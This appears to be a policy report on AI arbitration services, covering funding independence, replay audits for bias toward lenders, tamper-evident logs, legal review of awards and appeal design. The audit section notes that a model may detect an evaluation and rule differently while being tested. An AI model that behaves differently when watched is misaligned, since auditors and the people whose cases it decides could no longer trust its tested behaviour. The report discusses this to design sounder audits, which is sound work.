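Whoever approves a service's budget can influence the service, as the publishers who agree IPSO's budget can. A formula that ties the levy to the previous year's caseload would leave less to negotiate, although someone would have to revise it when costs changed.

Boards are harder to protect from funders. The sports bodies moved their money into a separate council but appointed 14 of its 22 members, who could outvote the other eight if they voted together. Assigning cases by formula helps, because the board then has fewer favours to give. But the board still has to write the test that models must pass, and lenders and AI companies will both have a stake in it. Consumer groups and courts could nominate as many members as the industry does, and each member could serve one non-renewable term. A member who hopes to work for a lender afterwards would still have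 a reason to favour lenders.

An endowment is the most independent source of income until it runs low. Meta's Oversight Board and the press regulator Impress both had trusts between themselves and their funders, and both became vulnerable when the money needed renewing. If the provider's funders could raise only $26 million, a 3 per cent return would let the service spend $3 million a year for about ten years. If free filing doubled the caseload to 20,000, the annual budget would rise to $4 million and the money would last just over seven years. A lender could use up the endowment faster by filing more claims, so even an endowed service should charge the extra cost of each case.

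Funders could also pay in advance, with each year's contribution covering the budget five years ahead. Starting this would take about $15 million, a fifth of the full endowment. If a funder stopped contributing, the provider would have five years to replace the money.

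## Auditing an AI arbitrator for bias towards its funders

A pooled levy or an endowment weakens a provider's reason to favour Alder Finance, but its rulings may still favour Alder. This is very hard to detect with human arbitrators, because the arbitrator in Ruth's case can't forget it and rule again on the same file with another lender's name on the ledger. A language model can rule again without remembering the first ruling, unless its operator has given it a memory of earlier cases. Running the same file again with one thing changed is called a replay test.

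An auditor can test for bias without knowing who should have won. If Ruth loses to Alder but beats a rival lender when the case files are otherwise identical, either the lender's name or chance changed the result. Repeating the test on a few hundred files can distinguish the two.

### How a replay audit works

The auditor first freezes the model version, the system prompt, the settings and any library of past awards that the model can search. If the provider updated the model during the audit, the auditor could not separate the effect of the update from the effect of the names.

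The auditor then draws past files at random. The provider should not select them, since it could leave out files that might reveal bias. Contested cases are the most useful, because a lender wins most uncontested ones regardless of its name. Files that the provider used to train the model are unsuitable, since the model may have learned their awards.

Each file goes through the model several times.

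| Run | What the auditor changes | What a change in the rulings would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | How much the model varies by chance |
| Name swap | The funder's name becomes that of a similar company that pays the provider nothing | Favouritism towards the funder |
| Names removed | The parties become "Claimant" and "Respondent" | A lean for or against companies the model recognises |
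| Role swap | The company that was claiming now defends | A burden of proof that follows the company instead of the claim |
| New version | The model's next release replaces the current one | The update has changed how the service decides |
| Instruction removed | One sentence of the system prompt disappears | How much that sentence is worth to each side |

The name swap has to cover the contract, the letterhead and the e-mail addresses. A real competitor's name is better than an invented one, because the model may know things about real companies.

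Swapping roles takes more work. Ruth could have refused to pay the $700 and waited for Alder to claim it, or paid under protest and claimed it back. The payment dates in dispute would be the same, but Alder would have to prove its case in the first version and Ruth in the second, so some rulings should change. A model that makes the customer prove her case both times may be biased.

Two human arbitrators should also decide each file in a sample of the same files, to show how often people disagree. They should see neither the parties' names nor the model's ruling, and receive a flat fee from someone who will never be a party. If they disagree on a fifth of the files, nobody can expect the model to match either of them much more than four times in five. The direction of the model's disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose the model differs from the blind arbitrators on 20 files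 out of 100. If it sided with the lender in ten of those and the borrower in ten, that would suggest ordinary differences of opinion, while 16 to four would suggest a lean towards lenders.

Hiring two human arbitrators for each of 100 files would cost $240,000, at $300 an hour and four hours a file. Replaying 300 files ten times each would cost $60,000 if a run costs $20. A provider could therefore afford to replay files before every model update and repeat the human comparison every year or two.

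Finally, the auditor publishes the counts, because readers learn very little from "no significant bias found". With a result such as "Alder's name changed 20 rulings out of 300, 15 in its favour and five against", anyone can redo the arithmetic. The auditor should also commit in advance to the list of tests. If a lender's name makes no difference, an auditor who tries it in 20 separate tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor could use a false alarm to embarrass a provider, and a provider could cite the risk of false alarms to dismiss a genuine finding.

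### How many cases an audit needs

Without replays, an auditor would have to compare how often funders win with how often other companies do. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 55 per cent win rate from a 50 per cent one, the auditor needs about 1,560 cases in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, telling 52 per cent from 50 would need about 9,800 in each group.

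Few providers could supply that many cases. If borrowers contest 6 per cent of Alder's 4,000 claims a year, collecting 1,560 cases would take six and a half years, and the provider would have changed its model several times by then. Even a clear result would not solve the base-rate problem, because Alder might keep better records than other lenders or settle its weak cases. A larger sample would measure the difference more precisely but would not remove this confounding.

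A replay test avoids this by comparing each file with itself. Alder's records are equally good in both runs, so the quality of its cases can't explain a difference. The auditor looks only at files whose rulings changed, because the others give no information about direction. If the name made no difference, the two runs would be interchangeable, and each change would be equally likely to go either way.

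In the Kleros experiment with 99 disputes, 11 rulings changed between two versions of Claude, ten of them in the company's favour. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2 per cent of the time. The 99 disputes were therefore enough to show that the update had shifted rulings towards the company, but not which version was right.

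A name swap also needs far fewer cases than a comparison of win rates. Suppose Alder wins 7 per cent of cases only because of its name and loses 2 per cent only because of its name, a net gain of five points. Detecting that with the same 80 per cent chance takes about 280 files, each run twice, whereas comparing win rates takes 3,120 separate cases.

Small counts limit what a replay can prove. If only five rulings change, all five would favour the same side by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs at least six changes to detect bias. A bias that alters one ruling in 100 would have about a one-in-20 chance of producing no changes in a replay of 300 files.

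### What a name swap misses

If the system prompt tells the model to treat a creditor's ledger as accurate until the customer disproves it, Ruth loses to both Alder and the rival, because both keep ledgers. Each of the 300 files gets the same ruling under either name, and the provider can truthfully publish a perfect score. The method therefore misses bias towards lenders as a class. This is its most important gap, because a consumer arbitration provider that depends on many lenders has more reason to favour lenders as a class than to favour one of them.

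Removing the sentence and running the files again would show its effect. If 25 in 100 contested rulings then changed in the borrower's favor, critics and defenders would know how much the rule had helped lenders, although they could still disagree about whether it was fair. When the bias comes from the model itself, there is no sentence to remove, and the auditor has to rely on the blind arbitrators. The auditor could still miss the bias if the panel were recruited from lenders' former lawyers, who might share it.

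Past files also leave out disputes that the service refused to accept. The borrower who says an Alder employee waived her fee by phone has no file for the auditor to sample, so the auditor should ask for a list of rejected cases and the reason for each rejection.

A provider may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. An arbitration provider could similarly send the auditor's files to a model with a less biased prompt. Even if the provider is honest, the model may detect that a batch of odd-looking files is an evaluation and rule differently. The best precaution is to submit test files through the usual intake, in the usual format and mixed with that day's real cases. But that requires two people willing to pose as the parties, and probably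 a regulator's permission, so the auditor also needs a way to check the rulings that real parties received.

### Showing which model made a ruling

Ruth learns nothing about her case from an audit of the March version if a different version decided it. The provider's records may show which version was used, but the provider controls them.

A tamper-evident log makes records hard to alter later. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file, so the provider can publish the hash without revealing anything about Ruth.

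When the model decides a case, the provider adds a numbered entry to the log. The entry records the model version, the time, and the fingerprints of the case file, the system prompt, the ruling and the previous entry. If somebody later rewrites entry 500, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. The provider could hide this by recalculating every later entry, so each night it also sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as a regulator or a newspaper that prints it. After that, the provider can't change earlier entries without creating a mismatch. Ruth gets a copy of her entry with her award and can check that it is still in the log.

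The log guarantees only that nobody has changed an entry since the provider wrote it. A dishonest provider could record version A from the start while using version B. To check for this, the auditor takes a sample of logged cases, loads the recorded version and prompt on a computer the provider doesn't control, and decides the cases again. Some rulings will differ by chance. If repeat runs show that the recorded version changes its answer 3 per cent of the time, about six of 200 stored rulings should disagree with the rerun. If 30 disagree, some of the stored rulings probably came from a different system.

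This is easiest with models that anyone can download, because the auditor can keep a copy. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can retire a version at any time, so the provider's contract would need to require the company to keep old versions available until the period for audits and challenges had ended.

### Correcting a biased judge

If an audit finds bias, the provider still has to decide what to do about it. Two papers from 2026 propose mathematical corrections for language models that act as judges, but both tested models that compare or grade chatbot answers, not arbitrators.

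In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) start with a fixed batch of items and a judge that scores each one. They make copies of the batch, each with one item changed in a way that shouldn't affect its score, such as new formatting. They score the copies and calculate Δ, the typical distance between the new scores and the old ones. They then choose a tolerance, τ, and an acceptable failure rate, δ. The finished method guarantees that the probability of such a change moving the scores by more than τ is at most δ.

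To get there, they pull all the scores towards a central value, which makes every difference smaller, and add a little random noise. The guarantee requires that, after the shrinking,

Δ < τ × √(δ/2)

The paper's main results use a tolerance of half a point and a failure rate of 1 per cent, so Δ must be below about 0.035 points. Most of the protection comes from the shrinking, and the noise provides less of it than the paper's description suggests. The formula sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and for a batch of 500 scores at these settings, the maximum is about 0.014 points per score.

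Feuer and colleagues tested four models on 500 difficult chatbot questions. The corrected scores had a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings, and over 80 per cent for most combinations of model and bias, so the correction lost some information but usually not much.

The guarantee requires a way to measure the bias, and it extends to an unknown bias only if that bias has no larger effect than those already measured. It applies to the batch tested, not to later cases, and it can fail if the researchers tried too few altered copies and underestimated Δ. It also doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal judgment as what the same judge would have given without the unwanted influence, so a judge that is consistently hard on borrowers could pass.

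Arbitration creates a further difficulty because one side has to win, and shrinking the scores can reduce bias without changing the winner. Suppose a model scores Alder's case out of ten and Alder wins with anything above five. The case would score 4.8 without Alder's name, but the name adds 0.6, so Alder wins with 5.4. Pulling every score halfway towards five changes the neutral score to 4.9 and the biased one to 5.2. The bias falls from 0.6 points to 0.3, but Alder still wins only because of its name. Adding enough noise to hide the difference would leave close cases to chance, which few losing parties would accept. For awards of money, shrinking would move every award towards the average and undercompensate people with unusually large losses.

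The measurement of Δ is the more useful part for arbitration, since a provider could use it to decide whether a model is fit to judge at all. Feuer and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Trust or Escalate, which lets a model decide a case only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or leaves it undecided. An arbitration service could adapt this by sending a case to a human arbitrator whenever swapping the names changes the ruling.

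*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence group by group instead. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that the lender should win in 100 cases where the lender filed the longer brief, but human arbitrators find for the lender in only 65 of them. The method would lower its confidence in such cases to about 65 per cent. This correction can change who wins, because a lender that started at 55 per cent might then fall below half.

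In tests on five collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method cut the median error due to the order of the answers by about 64 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the best competing methods. It cut the error due to answer length by 60 per cent, compared with 22 per cent, and the error due to favouritism towards the judge's own family of models by 46 per cent, compared with 31 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying which groups to look for reduced the errors further, and an arbitration provider could specify "cases involving our largest customer" as one of its groups.

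The method needs human decisions to correct towards. If a provider used its own old awards, and the arbitrators who made them had favoured repeat players, it would teach the model to favour them too. The blind arbitrators' rulings would be a better target, but there would be few of them, and the method's guarantees are weaker for small groups. After correction, the error from answer order was 2.8 per cent in the largest collection, with 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4 per cent in the smallest, with 709. The method could also correct the model's confidence in Alder's cases without establishing whether Alder's name, its paperwork or its choice of cases had caused the error, which only a replay can do.

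### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration or mediation. According to *Recital 61* of the Act, the alternative dispute resolution category applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Binding arbitration meets that condition, but the rulings of the EU's content-appeal bodies, which platforms may ignore, and the verdicts of a service like Objection probably do not.

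The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, treats a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, because the draft is so close to the decision. By that logic, a tool like the American Arbitration Association's would be high-risk if arbitrators used it in the EU, even though a human signs the award. The recital says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", which is hard to reconcile with a service that has no human arbitrator. But a recital explains a law and does not create a duty by itself.

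The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk list on 19 May 2026, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) concluded from them that arbitration is covered. *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter* (2026), by the law professor Appleton, supported including it. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026), which several institutions signed, focused on whether such institutions count as dispute resolution bodies under the Act. The answer will affect which duties fall on the provider and which on the arbitrator.

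None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. A system already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so a private provider has a reason to launch early. Nobody yet knows whether replacing the model with its next version would count as a significant change, but the Kleros experiment suggests it should.

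The Act does not require an outside audit of AI arbitrators. The developer assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, which include checking the training and test data for bias, keeping automatic logs and allowing human oversight. The logs don't have to be tamper-evident. The bias checks cover harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination. Favouring a large customer might infringe the right to a fair hearing, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check for it.

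India's draft rules are stricter in some ways. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published in June, would require technical, legal and ethical audits of every AI system in the courts at least once a year. Each court would keep a register of its systems, their suppliers, their audits and any incidents. Suppliers would have to document their models' design and training data and let the court's AI staff inspect them. Courts could not reach an outcome by algorithm alone, and the Chief Justice could not waive that ban.

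The court would have to conduct the audits "in-house", and could not share code, algorithms or data with any private company for an audit elsewhere. This caution is understandable because courts hold sensitive records. The restriction is also less of a problem for a court than for a private provider, because judges don't depend on litigants for business. If an arbitration provider copied the rule, the organisation with the funder conflict would be examining itself, and nobody else could repeat its tests.

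Public comment on the draft rules closed on 15 July 2026. They were still a draft in September, when Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026) argued that arbitration should not adopt them wholesale. A court is a single public institution, while in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the provider each use AI for their own purposes. The draft covers courts, tribunals and statutory commissions, so it would not apply to private arbitrations like the 4,155 that one arbitrator handled for Axis Bank.

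### Who should hire the auditor

An auditor whom the provider picks and pays has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the issuer. A provider could ask three firms how they would test for bias and hire the one whose plan is least likely to find it. For example, a test that only swaps names would almost certainly miss the bias of a provider that favours all lenders.

A regulator or an independent board should therefore choose the auditor, ideally by lot, as the Gujarat experiment did, and pay a fixed fee from a fund to which providers must contribute. The EU already does part of this for some other high-risk systems. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission picks the outside assessor and the company being assessed pays. This arrangement doesn't cover AI for dispute resolution, but it could work there too.

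A second team can check an audit by running a random fifth of the first auditor's files on the same frozen version of the arbitrator and counting the changed rulings. This checks the audit, not the awards themselves, which nobody can recheck as Gujarat's engineers rechecked a chimney. The two counts won't match exactly, but an auditor who reported four changed rulings where the second team found 30 would need to explain the difference.

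The auditor also needs to be independent of the companies whose models it tests. A consultancy that helps AI companies sell to lenders has reason to please both. The provider's largest customers should have no say in which tests are run, but consumer groups could propose some. The contract should let the auditor publish the counts without the provider's permission, because a provider that can block a bad report has little to fear from the audit.

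## Appeals against AI rulings

An audit might show that the service that ruled against Ruth favors Alder Finance, but that wouldn't get her $700 back. Somebody would have to reopen her case, and American law gives the losing side in an arbitration very few ways to make that happen.

### What a court will review

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can set aside an award if a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or "undue means", or if an arbitrator showed "evident partiality" or corruption. It can also do so if the arbitrators committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence, or exceeded their powers. These are the only four grounds, as Berkoff (2026) notes in *Current Month*, and misreading the contract is not one of them. If the model rules that Ruth's payments count only from the day they arrive, a judge who disagrees with that reading must still let the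 award stand.

Some federal appeals courts also recognise "manifest disregard" of the law, but they disagree about what it means. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the Ninth Circuit requires proof that the arbitrator understood and correctly stated the law and then ignored it. This is already hard to prove about a person, and it is unclear what would prove that a language model understood a rule. Law360's *Justices Pass On Reviewing MS Drug Arbitration Feud* reported that in November 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court again declined to review a case that could have settled the matter.

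Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the parties can't add their own grounds for overturning an award. In Hall Street v. Mattel (2008), a landlord and the toy company had agreed that a federal judge could overturn their arbitrator's award for legal errors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not allow this, but the Court left room for state law to do so. California's highest court accepted such an agreement the same year. A lender could therefore offer its Californian borrowers a proper appeal to a court, but it has little reason to.

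Some providers sell appeals themselves. The American Arbitration Association and JAMS let a panel of arbitrators correct serious mistakes, but only if both sides have agreed to it, usually in the original contract. The panel comes from the provider whose ruling is under appeal, so it has an interest in pleasing the same customers.

Evident partiality is the closest of the four statutory grounds to a funder conflict, and courts disagree about how to prove it. The Ninth Circuit set aside the award in Monster's favor because the arbitrator had not disclosed his share in JAMS. The Sixth Circuit, in Uhl v. Komatsu Forklift (2008), required "specific facts that indicate improper motives". The Second Circuit refused to set aside a $392 million award against an Occidental Petroleum company, which argued to the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit's approach makes arbitrators' duty to disclose "largely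 irrelevant", according to Steptoe's *Vacating Arbitral Awards*.

Ruth would struggle under any of these tests. The Act refers to partiality in the arbitrators, so if Alder's owner holds a third of the provider but the person who signs the award has no stake, she must persuade a judge that the provider's interest counts as the arbitrator's. If no person signs, she could perhaps show that Alder's name changes the model's rulings, but she could not point to a motive. The provider holds the best evidence, such as the system prompt and the exact model version. She also has only three months under the Act from receiving the award to serve her challenge.

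### Whether software can make an award

In *The Silicon Arbiter*, the Boston lawyer David Evans (2026) argues that American courts can't enforce an award made without a human. He reasons that words in a statute keep the meaning they had when Congress passed it. When Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925, an arbitrator was a person, and the Act's grounds for overturning an award, such as corruption and partiality, make sense only for someone capable of wrongdoing. Evans adds that the parties' consent can't change this. If two companies agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, their contract may bind them to the result, but a court can't confirm that result as an award under the Act.

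Evans also describes opposing views. The law professor Imre Szalai stresses that the merchants who lobbied for the Act wanted quick, flexible procedures that the parties chose themselves, which could include a machine. Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal law that forbids AI arbitrators. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only human arbitrators, but concludes that each state may then decide whether to allow AI ones.

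The wording of the four grounds is Evans's best evidence. His use of *Hall Street* is less convincing, because that case limited what judges may review and did not consider whom the parties may appoint. No American court appears to have ruled on the question.

If Evans is right, Alder could not use the Act's quick procedure to turn a model's ruling into a judgment against Ruth. It would have to sue her on the contract, and she could defend herself. This would help people a company still has to collect from, but it would do less for customers of an exchange like Lemon, which already holds the disputed money.

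Evans's reading also offers little protection against bias when a human signs the award. He thinks the American Arbitration Association's tool is probably lawful because its arbitrators can change or reject the draft. However, he suggests that Congress add new grounds for setting aside an award, including "systematic bias", and let courts examine how the AI system works. With those changes, Ruth could show a judge the results of a replay test.

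### Careless awards in court

In Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), lawyers said AI was leading to more challenges to awards. In the best-known challenges, a party accuses an arbitrator of carelessness.

John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, lost his arbitration in January 2025. The arbitrator had issued a long award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia claimed that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained facts not in evidence, such as the success of horror content on Roblox, a children's gaming platform. A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a human had written that paragraph, and it answered that the passage was probably AI-generated.

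Valve replied that LaPaglia's only evidence was a chatbot's opinion of one paragraph. It added that an arbitrator had recently punished his lawyer in the arbitration for filing AI-invented citations. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the case without deciding who had written the award, because the dispute did not meet the $75,000 minimum for this kind of federal case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). Ruth, with $700 at stake, would almost certainly have to go to a state court.

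On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because AI had invented every legal authority he cited, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation for adults, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from Santé Québec, the provincial health authority. Its contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but it gave notice nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. The arbitrator upheld the deadline and dismissed the claim.

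The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the irregularity had to be serious enough to undermine the process. It met that test because the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and he had not checked them, which amounted to handing over his decision. A few wrong citations on a side issue would not have been enough. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

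An American court might have let the same award stand. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award, since judges generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

One challenger could show a judge a fact from outside the record, and the other could show citations to cases that don't exist. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without such errors. Detecting bias would be harder still. A model that favours Alder can quote the contract accurately and cite real cases, just as the models that favoured their own makers cited genuine research. The Quebec court listed hidden bias among the dangers of AI, but it ruled on the fake authorities. Its test might still cover a secret instruction to trust lenders' ledgers, if a borrower could obtain it.

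A California law enacted in September 2026 restricts arbitrators directly, barring them from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574*, 2026). Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* had predicted that an earlier draft, which contained the same sentence, would make the Association's tool "virtually unusable" in the state. The law's effect depends largely on whether editing a machine's draft counts as delegating. The new section sets no penalty and does not specify whether a court should set aside an award when the arbitrator has violated it. Horton has warned that a complete ban might also conflict with the federal Act.

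### What a human reviewer can catch

The usual answer to these worries is to have a person check the model's work. An attentive reviewer would have caught the invented authorities in Quebec, but would probably have missed a slant. Suppose the draft in Ruth's case holds that a payment counts when it arrives. The contract doesn't specify when a payment counts, the reasoning is sound and the dates are right, so the reviewer signs. The same person might have ruled for Ruth if they had decided the case without a draft. A reviewer who sees one file at a time also cannot notice that the close cases keep going to the lender.

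The draft also changes how the reviewer sees the case. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that even writing a summary means choosing which facts matter, and that people struggle to set aside the first account they read. He expects arbitrators who rely on such tools to turn gradually from authors into editors, and then into mere publishers.

Figures on how often reviewers change a machine's decision are scarce, and there seem to be none for arbitration. In Poland, job centre clerks could overrule software that sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The software may have been nearly always right, but the clerks also had little time and had to justify any change. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the moderation decisions that EU users contested, many of which software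 had made. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the clerks saw everybody and the platforms reviewed only contested decisions, but complaints do help reviewers find possible mistakes.

In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report, 2026), two lawyers said that fewer than ten arbitrators were reviewing the drafts of the American Arbitration Association's AI tool when it was new. Two others said that it was not yet known how closely arbitrators reviewed the drafts, and that this might vary by arbitrator.

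A provider could measure how much its drafts influence reviewers by having the model write two awards for each of 200 old contested files, one for the lender and one for the borrower. Half the reviewers would see the first draft and half the second. If the lender won 70 per cent of the time when the draft favoured it and 45 per cent when the draft favoured the borrower, the draft would be changing the outcome in at least a quarter of the cases. If the two figures were close, the drafts would be having little effect on the reviewers' decisions.

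The EU's revised directive on consumer dispute resolution, adopted in 2025, gives parties the right to ask for a person to review the outcome of a procedure that used automated means. The right applies to bodies that meet the directive's standards and depends on national laws to put it into effect. The review happens only if the consumer asks for it, and the reviewer may well work for the body that ran the software.

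Reviewers can have a conflict of interest even if their pay doesn't depend on the result. Brokerage arbitrators earn the same fee whoever wins, and the evidence suggests that they lower their awards to get the next case. Reviewers could face stronger pressure. If ten people evenly share 2,000 reviews a year at $600 each, each earns $120,000, and the provider decides who stays on the list. They would know without being told that Alder is a valued customer and that rewriting drafts costs the provider money.

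### Who appeals

An appeal system can bias results even if the model and the reviewers are fair. The law professor Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that repeat players in court care about rules as well as individual cases, so they settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them and keep fighting those that might set a good one.

Suppose an appeal costs $3,000. If Ruth has a 40 per cent chance of winning back $700, her appeal is worth $280, so she does not appeal. Alder faces 200 disputes a year about late payment dates, worth $140,000 in total. If a successful appeal would settle how the service treats all of them, a 10 per cent chance of winning is worth $14,000, so Alder appeals.

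Suppose a service decides 2,000 contested cases a year and makes 200 mistakes, 100 in favour of lenders and 100 in favour of borrowers. Lenders appeal against 50 of the mistakes that hurt them, and borrowers against two. If every appeal succeeds, 98 borrowers and 50 lenders are left with a wrong award. The remaining mistakes therefore favour lenders, although the model's original mistakes were evenly split.

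The effect can compound with an AI arbitrator. A sensible provider would study the reversed rulings and adjust the AI's instructions to avoid repeating the errors. In this example, it would have 50 corrections from lenders' appeals and two from borrowers' appeals. After a few rounds, the model itself would favour lenders, and the provider could truthfully describe every change as correcting an error.

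### Five ways to build an appeal

Making appeals free for one-shot parties removes the simplest obstacle. People appeal when it is easy, as EU users do through platforms' free internal systems. The award should come with a notice of the right to appeal, and replying to it should be enough to file one. The reviewer should work from the existing file, and the company should not collect until the appeal is over. A company that appeals should pay for both sides. Some borrowers will appeal without real grounds, but most of those appeals would take little time to review. People who never answered the original claim are unlikely to answer this notice either.

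Random review reaches some of the people who don't appeal. If the service above had an outsider re-decide 200 of its unappealed rulings each year, the sample would include about ten wrong awards against borrowers and five against lenders. At $1,200 a file, this would cost $240,000, or $120 for each case the service decides. It would correct only about a tenth of the remaining mistakes, so it is mainly useful for measuring them. If errors were equally likely to hurt either side, a split at least that lopsided against borrowers would still occur about 15 per cent of the time, so the service would need several years of samples to be sure of a bias. The provider should adjust its model using these cases instead of the appeals, because they are selected at random.

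Having an outside body hear appeals deals with the reviewer's own conflict of interest. In England, when someone admits a debt in the online money claims system and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The judge gains nothing by agreeing with the algorithm. California's new law takes a smaller step in this direction. Providers that join the state's voluntary certification scheme used to need their own procedures for complaints about arbitrators' ethics. The State Bar, or an organisation it approves, will now investigate these complaints and may publish the names of those that broke the rules, but the new law gives it no power to change an award. A body that could change awards would need a levy or other income that no lender controls, and lenders would need to have no say in which body hears their appeals.

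A second model is the cheapest way to hear appeals. It should come from another maker and have instructions from someone other than the provider, or it will repeat many of the first model's mistakes. But the choice of the second model matters as much as the choice of the first. If only Lemon could appeal from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5, its customers would keep at most three of their 14 wins. If only customers could appeal, they would end up with at most 17. It is better to use the second model to find disagreements and send those files to a person.

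Reopening old cases is the only one of the five that helps people who lost before the bias was discovered. The three-month deadline for a court challenge will usually have passed before audit results come out, and the National Arbitration Forum agreed to stop collection on its old awards only after a class action. A provider could avoid this problem by writing the remedy into its rules. If an audit found a bias above a fixed size, the provider would rerun every contested case the faulty version had decided, and an outside arbitrator would re-decide those whose outcome changed. Rerunning 240 of Alder's cases ten times each, at $20 a run, would cost $48,000. The company would have to agree in advance to repay what it had collected, and the provider would have to keep the old version and the case files.

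Lenders would object that they could never treat a case as closed, much as Judge Friedland worried that the ruling against JAMS would unsettle final awards. A time limit, such as three years, would answer much of that objection. Borrowers would also lose some certainty if the audit found that the model had favored them.

| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free appeal for one-shot parties | Corrects mistakes that the loser notices | Many losers still won't appeal |
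| Random review of unappealed rulings | Measures mistakes nobody complained about | Corrects few of them |
| Outside body | Removes the reviewer's dependence on the provider | Needs secure funding and power over awards |
| Different model | Flags doubtful rulings cheaply | May share the first model's lean |
| Reopening after an audit | Helps people who lost to a hidden bias | Unsettles final awards; needs old records |

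Free appeals to an outside body, combined with random review, would help someone like Ruth most. The outside body is the most important part because the other measures all rely on someone to re-decide the case, and that person should not depend on the provider for their next job.

### People who never agreed to be judged

A reporter whose story Objection judged had no contract with anyone involved and no award to set aside under the Federal Arbitration Act. The remedy would be a libel suit against the company. In the United States, a well-known reporter would probably have to prove that the company knew the verdict was false or published it recklessly, and the company could answer that the verdict was an opinion. If a biased panel of models gave plausible reasons, the company would be almost immune from such a suit.

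An appeal inside the service is a poor substitute because the reporter must hand over notes and at least appear to accept that the tribunal has some authority over the story. Refusing may be counted as a sign of weakness. A right of reply, such as the one Objection offered, has the same drawbacks.

Because the reporter never consented, the service should bear the burden. It could withhold the verdict until an outside reviewer, paid by the complainant, had checked it, whether or not the reporter took part. The reviewer should be able to hear from the reporter's editor in confidence about anonymous sources, and should not count silence as evidence for either side. If the verdict were later overturned, the service would have to publish a correction as prominently as the original and remove the verdict's effect from any score given to the reporter.

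The EU's content-appeal bodies also judge people who did not choose to use them, as when a user asks the Dublin centre to have someone else's post removed. The person who wrote the post has some protection, since the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling, and the writer can contest the removal if it does. Because the rulings aren't binding, Meta can ignore most of those in favour of its users, but these bodies can also do less harm to everyone else.
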